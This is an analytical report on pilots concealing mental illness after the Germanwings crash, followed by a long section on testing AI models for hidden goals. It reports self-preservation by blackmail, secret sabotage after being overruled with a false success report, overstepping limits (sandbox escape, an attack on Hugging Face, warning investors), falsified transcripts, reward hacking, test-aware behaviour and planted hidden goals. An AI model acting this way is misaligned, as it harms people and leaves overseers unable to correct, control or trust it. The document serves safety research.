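Several doctors had the information that the airline lacked. The BEA thought those treating his mental illness probably knew he was a pilot, but none of them contacted the authorities. They tried to persuade him to get more help and signed him off work, probably assuming he would stay at home.

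German law gave the doctors reason to be cautious. A doctor who unlawfully reveals a patient's secrets can face up to a year in prison. Another section of the criminal code allows anyone to break the law to avert an imminent danger, if the interest they protect clearly outweighs the one they harm. This general rule does not specify when a sick pilot counts as an imminent danger. A doctor who reported him would have needed a court to agree that the exception applied, while a doctor who said nothing ran little legal risk.

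Canada, Israel and Norway require doctors to report some pilots who are unfit to fly, even without the patient's consent. Such a law might have kept the co-pilot on the ground in March 2015, since by then a doctor had recommended hospital treatment. But it might also have discouraged him from seeing a doctor at all. Romain Bévillard, who was deputy head of the BEA's investigation, argued in *Germanwings 4U 9525* (2016) that governments need to address confidentiality rules and pilots' fear of losing their licences together.

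### How many pilots conceal illness

Evidence that pilots hide depression goes back to before the crash. Between 1992 and 1997, an American medical advice service took calls from 1,200 pilots whose doctors had diagnosed depression and advised antidepressants. At the time, the FAA did not allow pilots to fly on these drugs. According to figures the BEA cites, about 60 per cent of the callers said they would refuse the medication and keep flying. Another 15 per cent meant to take it and keep flying without telling the FAA. The other 25 per cent said they would take sick leave, get treatment and return once a medical examiner had cleared them.

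So about 900 of the 1,200 planned to keep flying either untreated or without official supervision. These pilots had chosen to call an advice line, so they may not be typical, and they may not have done what they planned. But it is hard to see why many would have falsely claimed that they intended to break the rules.

A 2003 study used blood and tissue samples, so its findings did not depend on what pilots were willing to say. It found traces of common antidepressants in 61 pilots who had died in American civil aviation accidents between 1990 and 2001. Only seven of them had ever reported a disqualifying psychological condition to the FAA, and only three of those seven had reported taking an antidepressant. The study showed that pilots concealed their treatment, but not that the drugs or the depression caused the accidents.

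*Airplane Pilot Mental Health and Suicidal Thoughts* (Wu and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of an anonymous web survey of airline pilots carried out in 2015, after the Germanwings crash. Of the 1,848 pilots who completed a standard depression questionnaire, 233 (12.6 per cent) scored above the usual threshold for depression. Seventy-five pilots, about 4 per cent, reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. Only about half of those who opened the survey finished it, so pilots with an interest in the subject may be over-represented. A high score is also not a diagnosis.

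*Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reports a survey of 3,765 American pilots. Fifty-six per cent said they had at some point avoided health care or changed how they sought it because they feared losing their medical certificate. About 27 per cent said they had withheld or misrepresented information on a written health questionnaire. The respondents were volunteers, and many were not airline pilots. The questions covered physical as well as mental health, so the figures do not show how many pilots hide depression.

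Each of these sources has weaknesses, but their methods differ enough that the same bias is unlikely to explain all their findings. Together they are good evidence that many pilots hide illness, often because they fear losing their certificates. Heavy penalties for disclosure therefore encourage pilots to withhold information that medical examiners need.

The surveys also show that suicidal thoughts are too common among pilots to identify a dangerous one on their own. If even 1 per cent of airline pilots have had such thoughts in the past two weeks, that is thousands of people worldwide. The BEA found 12 cases since 1980 in which a crew member had crashed an aircraft deliberately, might have done so, or had endangered a flight because of a mental disorder. Nobody died in five of them. Nearly everyone flagged by a test for suicidal thoughts would therefore be harmless, as with polygraph screening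 for spies.

### Reforms in Europe

The BEA made 11 recommendations. Four concerned medical confidentiality. They asked the World Health Organization, the European Commission, the German transport ministry and the German Medical Association to clarify when doctors should report a dangerous patient, and to protect those who did so. Two asked the European aviation safety agency (EASA) to collect better data on pilots who become incapacitated in flight, and two asked EASA and the airlines' trade association to reduce the financial damage of losing a licence. The remaining three, all addressed to EASA, called for:

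- specific follow-up for pilots with a history of mental illness
- rules allowing some pilots to fly while taking antidepressants under medical supervision
- wider use of peer support, in which trained pilots help colleagues in confidence

The BEA warned that adopting only some of these measures could do harm. For example, if doctors must report sick pilots but those pilots still lose their income, pilots have a new reason to avoid doctors.

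Within three days of the crash, EASA had advised airlines to keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, so that a flight attendant would come in when one pilot left. Many airlines outside Europe already did this. Like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, the measure does not require airlines to know who is dangerous. A flight attendant could open the door for the returning pilot, and the BEA thought another person's presence might also interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrowed thinking.

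The rule has limits, because a flight attendant cannot fly the aircraft and may not understand what the pilot is doing. In two crashes on the BEA's list, in Japan in 1982 and Morocco in 1994, the captain acted deliberately and even a co-pilot could not prevent it. The rule also means opening the cockpit door more often and letting more people in, which could help a hijacker. In 2016 EASA relaxed its advice and let airlines decide after assessing their own risks. Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped the rule the following year.

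In 2018 the European Union adopted Regulation 2018/1042, which took effect in February 2021 after a delay during the pandemic. It requires airlines to ensure that pilots have had a psychological assessment before they start flying passengers, and to give them access to a support programme. The regulation also introduced alcohol testing during inspections and required airlines to test crew for drugs and alcohol in certain circumstances.

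These rules probably would not have prevented the Germanwings crash, because Lufthansa already had similar protections. The co-pilot had passed its psychological selection in 2008, before either of his known illnesses. He also had access to peer support through the Mayday Foundation, which had helped German flight crews since 1994. About 300 to 400 pilots used it each year, but the BEA found no record that he did. The regulation may still help pilots at other airlines by extending these kinds of protection to them, and a well-run support programme may reach people who would not have used an older one.

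### Reforms in the United States

The FAA has allowed some pilots to take certain antidepressants since 2010, but getting approval can be slow. A pilot with a normally disqualifying condition needs a special issuance, a certificate that the FAA grants case by case. According to the Dutch aviation news site Up in the Sky, the psychiatric review alone takes the FAA about 150 to 180 days. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, says it can take a pilot more than a year to get permission to use antidepressants and return to work.

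Pressure for change grew in late 2023, when prosecutors charged an off-duty Alaska Airlines pilot with trying to disable a jet's engines during a flight. He told police that he was having a nervous breakdown, according to the American news outlet KSL. The FAA then set up a committee on mental health. In 2024 the committee reported that the agency at first refuses a certificate to about 20 per cent of pilots and air traffic controllers who report a mental-health diagnosis, but permanently disqualifies only about 0.1 per cent.

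These figures suggest that pilots overestimate the risk of losing their careers for good. They have more reason to fear months without flying. A pilot with a mortgage may hide treatable depression for that reason alone, even if he knows the FAA will almost certainly let him return.

In August 2026 the FAA allowed medical examiners to reissue certificates themselves to some pilots with anxiety, depression and related conditions, according to *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA still has to approve the first certificate. In October officials described plans to reduce the backlog of medical reviews and simplify the requirements for certain conditions, according to *FAA Outlines Plans to Streamline Pilot Medical Certification* (Ryan, 2026).

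The FAA issued new guidelines on antidepressants on 18 November. Pilots already approved to take one can now return to flying 30 days after a dose change if medical records show they are stable. KSL had reported in September that a dose change could ground pilots for three months. The FAA also cut the waiting period after a pilot stops taking antidepressants from 90 days to 60. The old rules gave pilots a reason to stay on a dose that did not suit them, or to change it without telling anyone.

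Congress is considering broader changes. On 24 September 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act. The bill would give the FAA 18 months to update its medical rules and up to $15 million a year through fiscal 2028 to train more examiners and reduce the backlog (Ryan, 2026, *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill*). The FAA would also have two years to carry out the 2024 committee's applicable recommendations or explain to Congress why it had rejected them.

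On the same day, the Senate passed a second bill that would require the FAA to publish clear guidance on the medications pilots may take. A House committee had already approved a similar measure, as reported in *House Panel Advances FAA Medication Transparency Bill* (Ryan, 2026). The House passed its own version of the mental-health bill in September 2025, but the Senate's version differs, so the House has to vote again before either bill can become law. It had not voted by the end of September 2026, and Up in the Sky's later account of the November changes mentions no House vote.

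### Stricter screening or safer disclosure

Supporters of stricter screening can point out that 150 people died after a pilot with a known history of severe depression went more than five years without a formal psychiatric assessment. A yearly conversation with a general medical examiner is a weak safeguard when the possible harm is so large. Making it safer for pilots to disclose illness also depends on their honesty and judgement, which the illness may have damaged.

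Most of the specialists the BEA consulted opposed detailed psychiatric testing of every pilot. They said sudden psychosis is rare and impossible to predict, and that someone determined to appear healthy can defeat the available tests. Testing everyone would also ground many healthy pilots while they waited for results. The Aerospace Medical Association, an international professional body, reached the same conclusion in 2012 and again after the crash.

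Extra checks are easier to defend for pilots with a history of serious mental illness, because relapse is more common in this group than new illness is among other pilots. An examination is therefore more likely to find a problem. The BEA recommended such checks, though it noted that nobody had shown that follow-up could bring the risk down to 1 in 10,000. The extra checks may also discourage pilots from reporting a first illness, because a trainee who knows that an honest answer will mean years of psychiatric appointments and trouble getting insurance has good reason to lie on the form.

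The best evidence that a more permissive policy can be safe comes from Australia, which began allowing some pilots to take antidepressants in 1987. Researchers compared 481 holders of medical certificates who were prescribed these drugs between 1993 and 2004 with a matched group who were not. Those prescribed antidepressants had 18 accidents and 113 less serious incidents, compared with 15 accidents and 131 less serious incidents in the matched group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

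This is useful evidence that pilots can fly safely while taking antidepressants under supervision. But the study was far too small to provide evidence about deliberate crashes, which are so rare that we would expect none in either group. It also didn't measure whether more pilots disclosed their depression once the rules allowed treatment.

The evidence on peer support is weaker still. The BEA could not get good figures on how often pilots used these programmes or whether they worked, partly because the programmes are confidential. Project Wingman, run for American Airlines pilots, received three to five calls a day, so it clearly met a need. But nobody knows how many of the callers would otherwise have flown while unfit.

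The BEA spoke to doctors at EDF, the French electricity company, which gives nuclear plant workers who become medically unfit another job at the same salary. The doctors were confident that employees felt free to report illness. At SNCF, the French railway company, a driver who becomes unfit may lose income, and officials said that drivers worried about their medical examinations. This fits the idea that people are more open when their income is protected, but the evidence is only what a few officials believed about their own staff. EDF's teams are also small enough for colleagues to notice when someone is ill.

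There is good evidence that penalties lead pilots to conceal illness, but much less that reducing the penalties leads them to disclose it. The FAA's recent changes make it possible to test this. If fear of a long grounding has kept pilots silent, more of them should report depression now that the waits are shorter. Researchers could also repeat the anonymous surveys to see whether fewer pilots say they avoid care.

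Even if more pilots disclose illness, some will be too ill to recognise the danger or too frightened to admit it. The BEA therefore recommended that peer-support groups also take reports from families and colleagues. Relatives are more likely to call such a group if they expect the pilot to be treated and return to work than if they expect the call to end the pilot's career.

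## Testing an AI model's goals by its behaviour

An AI developer can test a model in the same situation many times, because each run can start from the same point with no memory of earlier ones. Developers therefore invent situations in which a model could misbehave, and count how often it does. An airline cannot repeat an illness in this way to count how often a pilot hides it.

### How a propensity test works

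A model's *propensity* is what it tends to do, whereas its *capability* is what it can do. A capability test is like a pilot's proficiency check. In a propensity test, the harmful act is usually easy, and the tester wants to know whether the model will choose it.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model that pays its invoices would hide a mistake to avoid being replaced. A tester invents a firm, writes some emails, connects the model to a simulated payment system and plants an error in the model's past work. One email warns that the firm will replace the model after its next mistake. A model's output varies from run to run, so the tester runs the scenario 100 times, and the model hides the error in 30 of them. That count alone doesn't show whether the warning made a difference, so the tester deletes the warning, changes nothing else and runs the scenario another 100 times. If the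 model now hides the error in only 2 runs, the threat of replacement explains most of the concealment.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used this method on AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other models. Each judge read transcripts in which a model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and had to label whether the model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In the standard version, the researchers included a sentence saying that developers would use transcripts with that label to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview, made by the AI company Anthropic, gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of 90 attempts. This fell to 16.7 per cent when the researchers reversed the sentence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, and was 27.8 per cent with no such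 sentence. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 per cent of attempts in the standard version and 3.3 per cent in the reversed one.

The transcripts and the right answer stayed the same, so the sentence must have caused the difference. This is fairly direct evidence of a goal nobody had assigned, to keep future models refusing such requests. It is weaker evidence about which company's models are more honest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in only 11.1 per cent of attempts, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. GPT-5.5 might have given the wrong label more often if the transcripts had covered other issues.

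Small details of a test can also change the result. The researchers first measured a rate of 50 per cent for Opus 4.8, because they had limited the length of its reasoning and some runs ended before it gave a label. When they raised the limit, the rate rose to 74.4 per cent.

### "Agentic Misalignment"

The best-known propensity tests come from *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025 on AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, for example by sending emails, instead of only answering questions. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, in the main scenario the researchers gave Claude Opus 4 control of the email system of an invented company, Summit Bridge. Some emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to take the model offline, and others implied that he was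 having an affair. The researchers had also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in up to 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic gave the same test to models from other companies. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In another scenario, the models could leak confidential documents to a competitor. In a third, deliberately extreme scenario, some models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die.

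DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the study, reports that all 16 models tested misbehaved in some way. Either a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's plans or a threat to replace the model was enough to produce harmful acts. When the researchers removed both, the models behaved properly. Instructions such as "do not blackmail" reduced the harm but did not end it.

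These results show how a latent intent can go unnoticed because it appears only under certain conditions. A tester who had given the same 16 models ordinary office work would have found nothing wrong with any of them. But Claude Opus 4's 96 per cent blackmail rate comes from one situation, which researchers had built so that the model had no ethical way to achieve its goal. It does not measure how likely the model is to blackmail someone in a real office.

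### Whether the scenarios were too contrived

Critics object that the scenarios resemble fiction. DLA Piper describes a language model as a kind of role-player that takes on whatever character its input text suggests. Stories about rogue AIs are common in models' training text, and placing an email about an affair next to one about a shutdown comes close to prompting the model to use the affair. Anthropic itself called the setup of the lethal scenario "extremely contrived", according to Fortune.

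Anthropic's later research partly supports this explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in stories. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of conversations without tool use, so it had little practice at behaving well as an agent. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

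If the models were playing a role, the study is weaker evidence of their lasting goals. Role-playing would not make them safe, because an agent that plays a blackmailer while connected to a real email account sends a real threat. Lynch and colleagues recount a case outside the laboratory that nobody had written to tempt an AI model. A volunteer who maintained a widely used software library rejected some code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

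The objection is more serious for anyone who uses the rates as predictions. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, accept that misbehaviour in a hostile test may not carry over to real use. They recommend testing a model in the setting where an organisation plans to use it, with the access it will have there. A government department would learn more by testing a model in a copy of its own document system than in Summit Bridge, though it would still have to guess which temptations the model might face.

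### How newer models score

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has blackmailed anyone in the original test. Other companies' models have probably improved too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and one about leaking documents on models from several companies. Every model clearly refused to leak documents, but in the blackmail scenario some runs reached the length limit before the model had finished refusing.

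The models may have improved, or the test may have stopped working. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of scenarios similar to the test. Examples of good behaviour alone reduced its misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent, and examples that also gave ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent. But training on scenarios so close to the test did not improve the model's behaviour in a separate set of audits. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. An employer who gave applicants the questions and good answers before an interview would have the same problem.

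Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two released models that Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training scenarios. The researchers also trained a model to advise *users* who faced ethical dilemmas, a task that looks nothing like the blackmail test. This reduced misbehaviour as much as the best examples had, with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better in the separate audits.

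That is good evidence that some of the improvement is real, but the blackmail scenario has been public since June 2025, so newer models may have been trained on text about it. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a proper test will need harder and less widely known scenarios.

Lynch and colleagues built scenarios to test models' goals by their behaviour, and ran each one 20 times per model. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment that would remove an AI's ability to report on its own states, and the project lead has overruled it. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment so that it had no effect. In one of those runs, it reported success and admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly. In another scenario, a founder closing his company asks the model to help him hide a $35,000 payment to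 himself.

| Runs out of 20 | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Openly interfered with it | Tampered with records for the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |

A single trustworthiness score would not fit these results. Grok 4.3 rarely interfered with the experiment but helped the founder in 19 of 20 runs. An obedient model will seldom sabotage its employer's work, but it may also help the employer commit fraud. Some models made the opposite mistake. In one run, GPT-5.5 discovered the founder's fraud and, after he told it to stop, used his laptop to warn his investors. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse in such a case and not act as enforcers.

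Twenty runs are also too few to show that a model never does something. A model that sabotages 5 per cent of its tasks would complete 20 runs without sabotage more than a third of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The researchers warn against ranking models by these figures, partly because they developed each scenario by trying it on particular models, which may have made those models especially likely to misbehave in it.

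### When the model recognises the test

People behave better when they know someone is assessing them, and models may do the same. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering or acting.

Anthropic looked for this effect in the 2025 study by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This does not prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because the runs were grouped by the model's own answer rather than at random. Something else in its reasoning might have led it both to suspect a test and to behave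 well.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published stronger evidence that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. They studied covert actions, in which a model hides something relevant from the people it works for. Covert actions fell when the researchers made models more aware of being tested and rose when they made them less aware. Special training had reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that part of the drop came from the model recognising the tests. Awareness can also grow during training. In one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent.

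In 2026, models varied widely in how often they showed awareness of being tested. Lynch and colleagues ran the sabotaged-experiment scenario 20 times with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote in 12 runs that it might be in a test. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5 runs, and models from other companies in at most 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not behave better when it mentioned a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8.

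Those counts include only cases where a model wrote that it recognised a test, and it may recognise one without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests of hacking skill in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation has reason to think that nothing it attacks is real. Similarly, a security guard might behave impeccably while his manager watches but fire at anything during an exercise in which he thinks he is using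 blanks, and the manager could not learn from either how the guard would behave on an ordinary night.

False information cannot explain every such case. To measure a capability, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately allowed it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The test therefore revealed a propensity as well.

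### What a clean result is worth

How much a clean result should reassure a developer depends on what an untrustworthy model would have done in the same test. Suppose 1 in 10 models of some kind would misuse their access, and that a bad model which does not recognise the test misbehaves in a quarter of runs. The chance that it gets through 20 runs without misbehaving is

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003.

If sound models never misbehave, 20 clean runs are strong evidence that a model is sound, leaving only about a 1 in 2,800 chance that it is bad.

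Now suppose every bad model recognises the test and behaves well throughout. Good and bad models then produce the same result, so after 20 clean runs the chance that the model is bad is still 1 in 10.

Probably only some bad models would recognise the test. If half do, a bad model has about a 50 per cent chance of a clean record, and a clean record lowers the chance that a model is bad only from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. More runs would hardly help, because a model that recognises the scenario once will probably recognise it again. The developer would do better to use a different scenario, or records of real work, in which the model has less reason to suspect a test.

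A failed test is easier to interpret than a pass. If a model misbehaves even though it might have recognised the test, the developer has found something it needs to fix, or at least explain. The failure may come from role-play or a badly written scenario, so it does not prove that the model has a lasting bad goal. But the developer can change the scenario and run it again on a model that has no memory of the first test, whereas an employee retaking a polygraph remembers the earlier questions.

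### A model that failed

In September 2026, OpenAI appears to have stopped a release because of a propensity test. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, meaning the actions its instructions and permissions allowed.

OpenAI withheld the model without having to establish why it overstepped. The FBI could likewise have removed Robert Hanssen's access without proving he was a spy. A developer that checks only whether a model stays within bounds does not have to answer the much harder question of what the model is ultimately trying to achieve.

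The decision shows that developers can find serious faults before release, and that at least one was willing to delay a product because of them. OpenAI had recently seen what such a fault could lead to. The decision does not show how well the tests predict behaviour, because nobody will learn what the model would have done if OpenAI had released it. The same problem arises with applicants who are refused a clearance.

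### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking tasks, with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI allowed an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

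The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating, but they thought the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

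The agents therefore knew they were being tested, and this made their behaviour worse. A model that aims to look trustworthy will behave well during a test, while one that aims to score highly may cheat. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably outside their task and joined it anyway.

Wijk and colleagues also found that, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, agents had falsified small parts. Propensity tests depend on transcripts, so a model that can alter them could hide the behaviour testers are looking for. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

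Earlier tests do not seem to have predicted the attack, but there had been warning signs, which, as in the Hanssen case, nobody put together. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a training run began leaving messages for one another in May. Late that month an OpenAI team saw them doing so and gaining internet access they were not supposed to have. In early July the company's security staff dealt with an outage the agents had caused, but those in charge did not know about the messages or understand their importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others.

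OpenAI later reviewed the training records of the model mainly responsible and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during one training run. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made it more likely later. The pattern would have been harder to recognise in May, because OpenAI had since improved its monitoring tools with the incident in mind. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, described the incident as a major warning.

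A standard propensity test would probably have missed the behaviour because it depended on an unusual combination of conditions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. The agents involved also spent enormous effort on their tasks and could find others with the same problem. A tester who gave one agent a solvable task and a modest time limit would have created none of these conditions. Developers now know to create them deliberately when testing.

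### Whether such tests can work at all

Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that no evaluation before deployment can detect what he calls an agentic insider threat, an agent that acquired a subtly wrong goal in training, passes its safety tests and misbehaves only in unfamiliar conditions. His reason is that, "by definition, the agent behaves correctly under evaluation and diverges only in deployment."

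Part of this is true but uninformative. If we define a perfect spy as someone who passes every polygraph, then no polygraph can catch a perfect spy. But we can't learn from this definition whether any perfect spies exist, or what share of real spies they make up. Even Ames passed his polygraphs while spying, but his charts showed warning signs.

Chu's conclusion is also broader than his definition. An agent that has passed all its developer's tests might fail one the developer did not think of. Claude Opus 4 would have passed any test without a threat or a conflict of goals, but it failed when Anthropic added them. To get from "passed these tests" to "would pass any test", Chu would need to show that the agent can tell every possible test from real use. Researchers have to settle by experiment whether models can do that.

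Models sometimes recognise tests and can behave differently when they do. But Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged experiments whether or not it mentioned a test, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of unreleased models. Many misaligned models therefore misbehave before deployment. However, testers would have recorded a misaligned model as sound if it behaved well only because it recognised the test, so these cases don't show how many such models there are. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

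Chu concludes that developers should rely mainly on monitoring agents in use. Monitoring is valuable for goals that drift after release, which no earlier test could have found. But he accepts that it cannot detect a dormant fault until something triggers it, and the first sign may be the harm itself. For such faults he suggests examining the model's internal workings, which a developer can do before release and without the model having to misbehave during a test. So even on Chu's definition, some checks before deployment might succeed.

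## Looking inside an AI model for hidden goals

Someone vetting a person has to infer intent from records, interviews and behaviour. An AI developer can also examine the text the model was trained on, record the calculations behind each answer, and often read the reasoning the model writes before it acts.

### Training data, activations and written reasoning

Suppose the model that pays a company's invoices secretly favours one supplier. Its *training data* might include thousands of documents praising that supplier. Its *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, might form a distinctive pattern whenever the supplier's name appears. Its *chain of thought* might include a stated preference for giving this supplier the work.

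Each kind of evidence about a model's goals has gaps. Nobody can read all the training data, and text can pass on a goal without stating it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a model do office tasks under secret instructions to sabotage Anthropic's work. They deleted the instructions and the model's private reasoning, then trained another model on what remained, which included flawed work and some open sabotage. When they gave the new model the words "The next time I'm deployed" to continue, it wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic by inserting backdoors.

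Activations are even harder to read because they are thousands of numbers without labels. The chain of thought is in ordinary language, but a model can leave things out of it.

To test how well auditors can use this evidence, researchers need models whose goals they already know, so they plant the goals themselves. No agency can plant goals in people, and the nearest equivalent in polygraph research is the staged theft.

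### Audits of models with planted goals

An alignment audit is a structured search for unintended goals in a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one as a game. They trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking (earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

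Marks and colleagues introduced a technique in which the auditor has a chat model write the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's. The model learns to keep its secret when it writes as the assistant, but that training may not apply when it writes as the user, so the invented user may mention things the assistant would not.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to play it repeatedly, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and often stuck with an early guess. Running many agents at once and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. The agents succeeded largely because they had tools for reading activations and a search engine for the training data, so an auditor who could only talk to the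 model would have been at a serious disadvantage. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so the figures may be too favourable.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader test than one model with one secret, building 56 models from Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the behaviour had appeared.

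Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An automated interrogator drew out confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove them. The researchers then trained the models on the rewritten answers and, in a tougher version, also penalised the original confessions. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting each and two ways of concealing it, they made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

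The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that had the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
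| Chat, plus a helper that had the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that wrote the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The best tools prompted the model rather than reading its internals. One model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and no tool for reading internals helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the invented users claimed to work for Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

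This seems to contradict Anthropic's earlier finding that reading internals was key. The models may explain the difference, since tools for reading internals helped slightly on some of the 56 and made results worse on others. Outsiders would still need special access to use the successful prompting tools, which require control over the exact text that goes into the model. An ordinary chat window does not give that control. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 game in which auditors without access to internals could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

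Altering models to make them honest did the most damage. These models often admitted to faults they did not have, much as innocent people can confess falsely under harsh questioning, and the agent wasted effort on the false admissions. In other cases the agent had good evidence and did not use it. For the model that faked programming solutions, one tool had picked up internal patterns related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

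Concealment training made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models that had learned from documents and received the milder version, but 22.2 per cent on those that had learned from conversations and received the tougher one. Nobody knows which group a model with an accidental goal would resemble.

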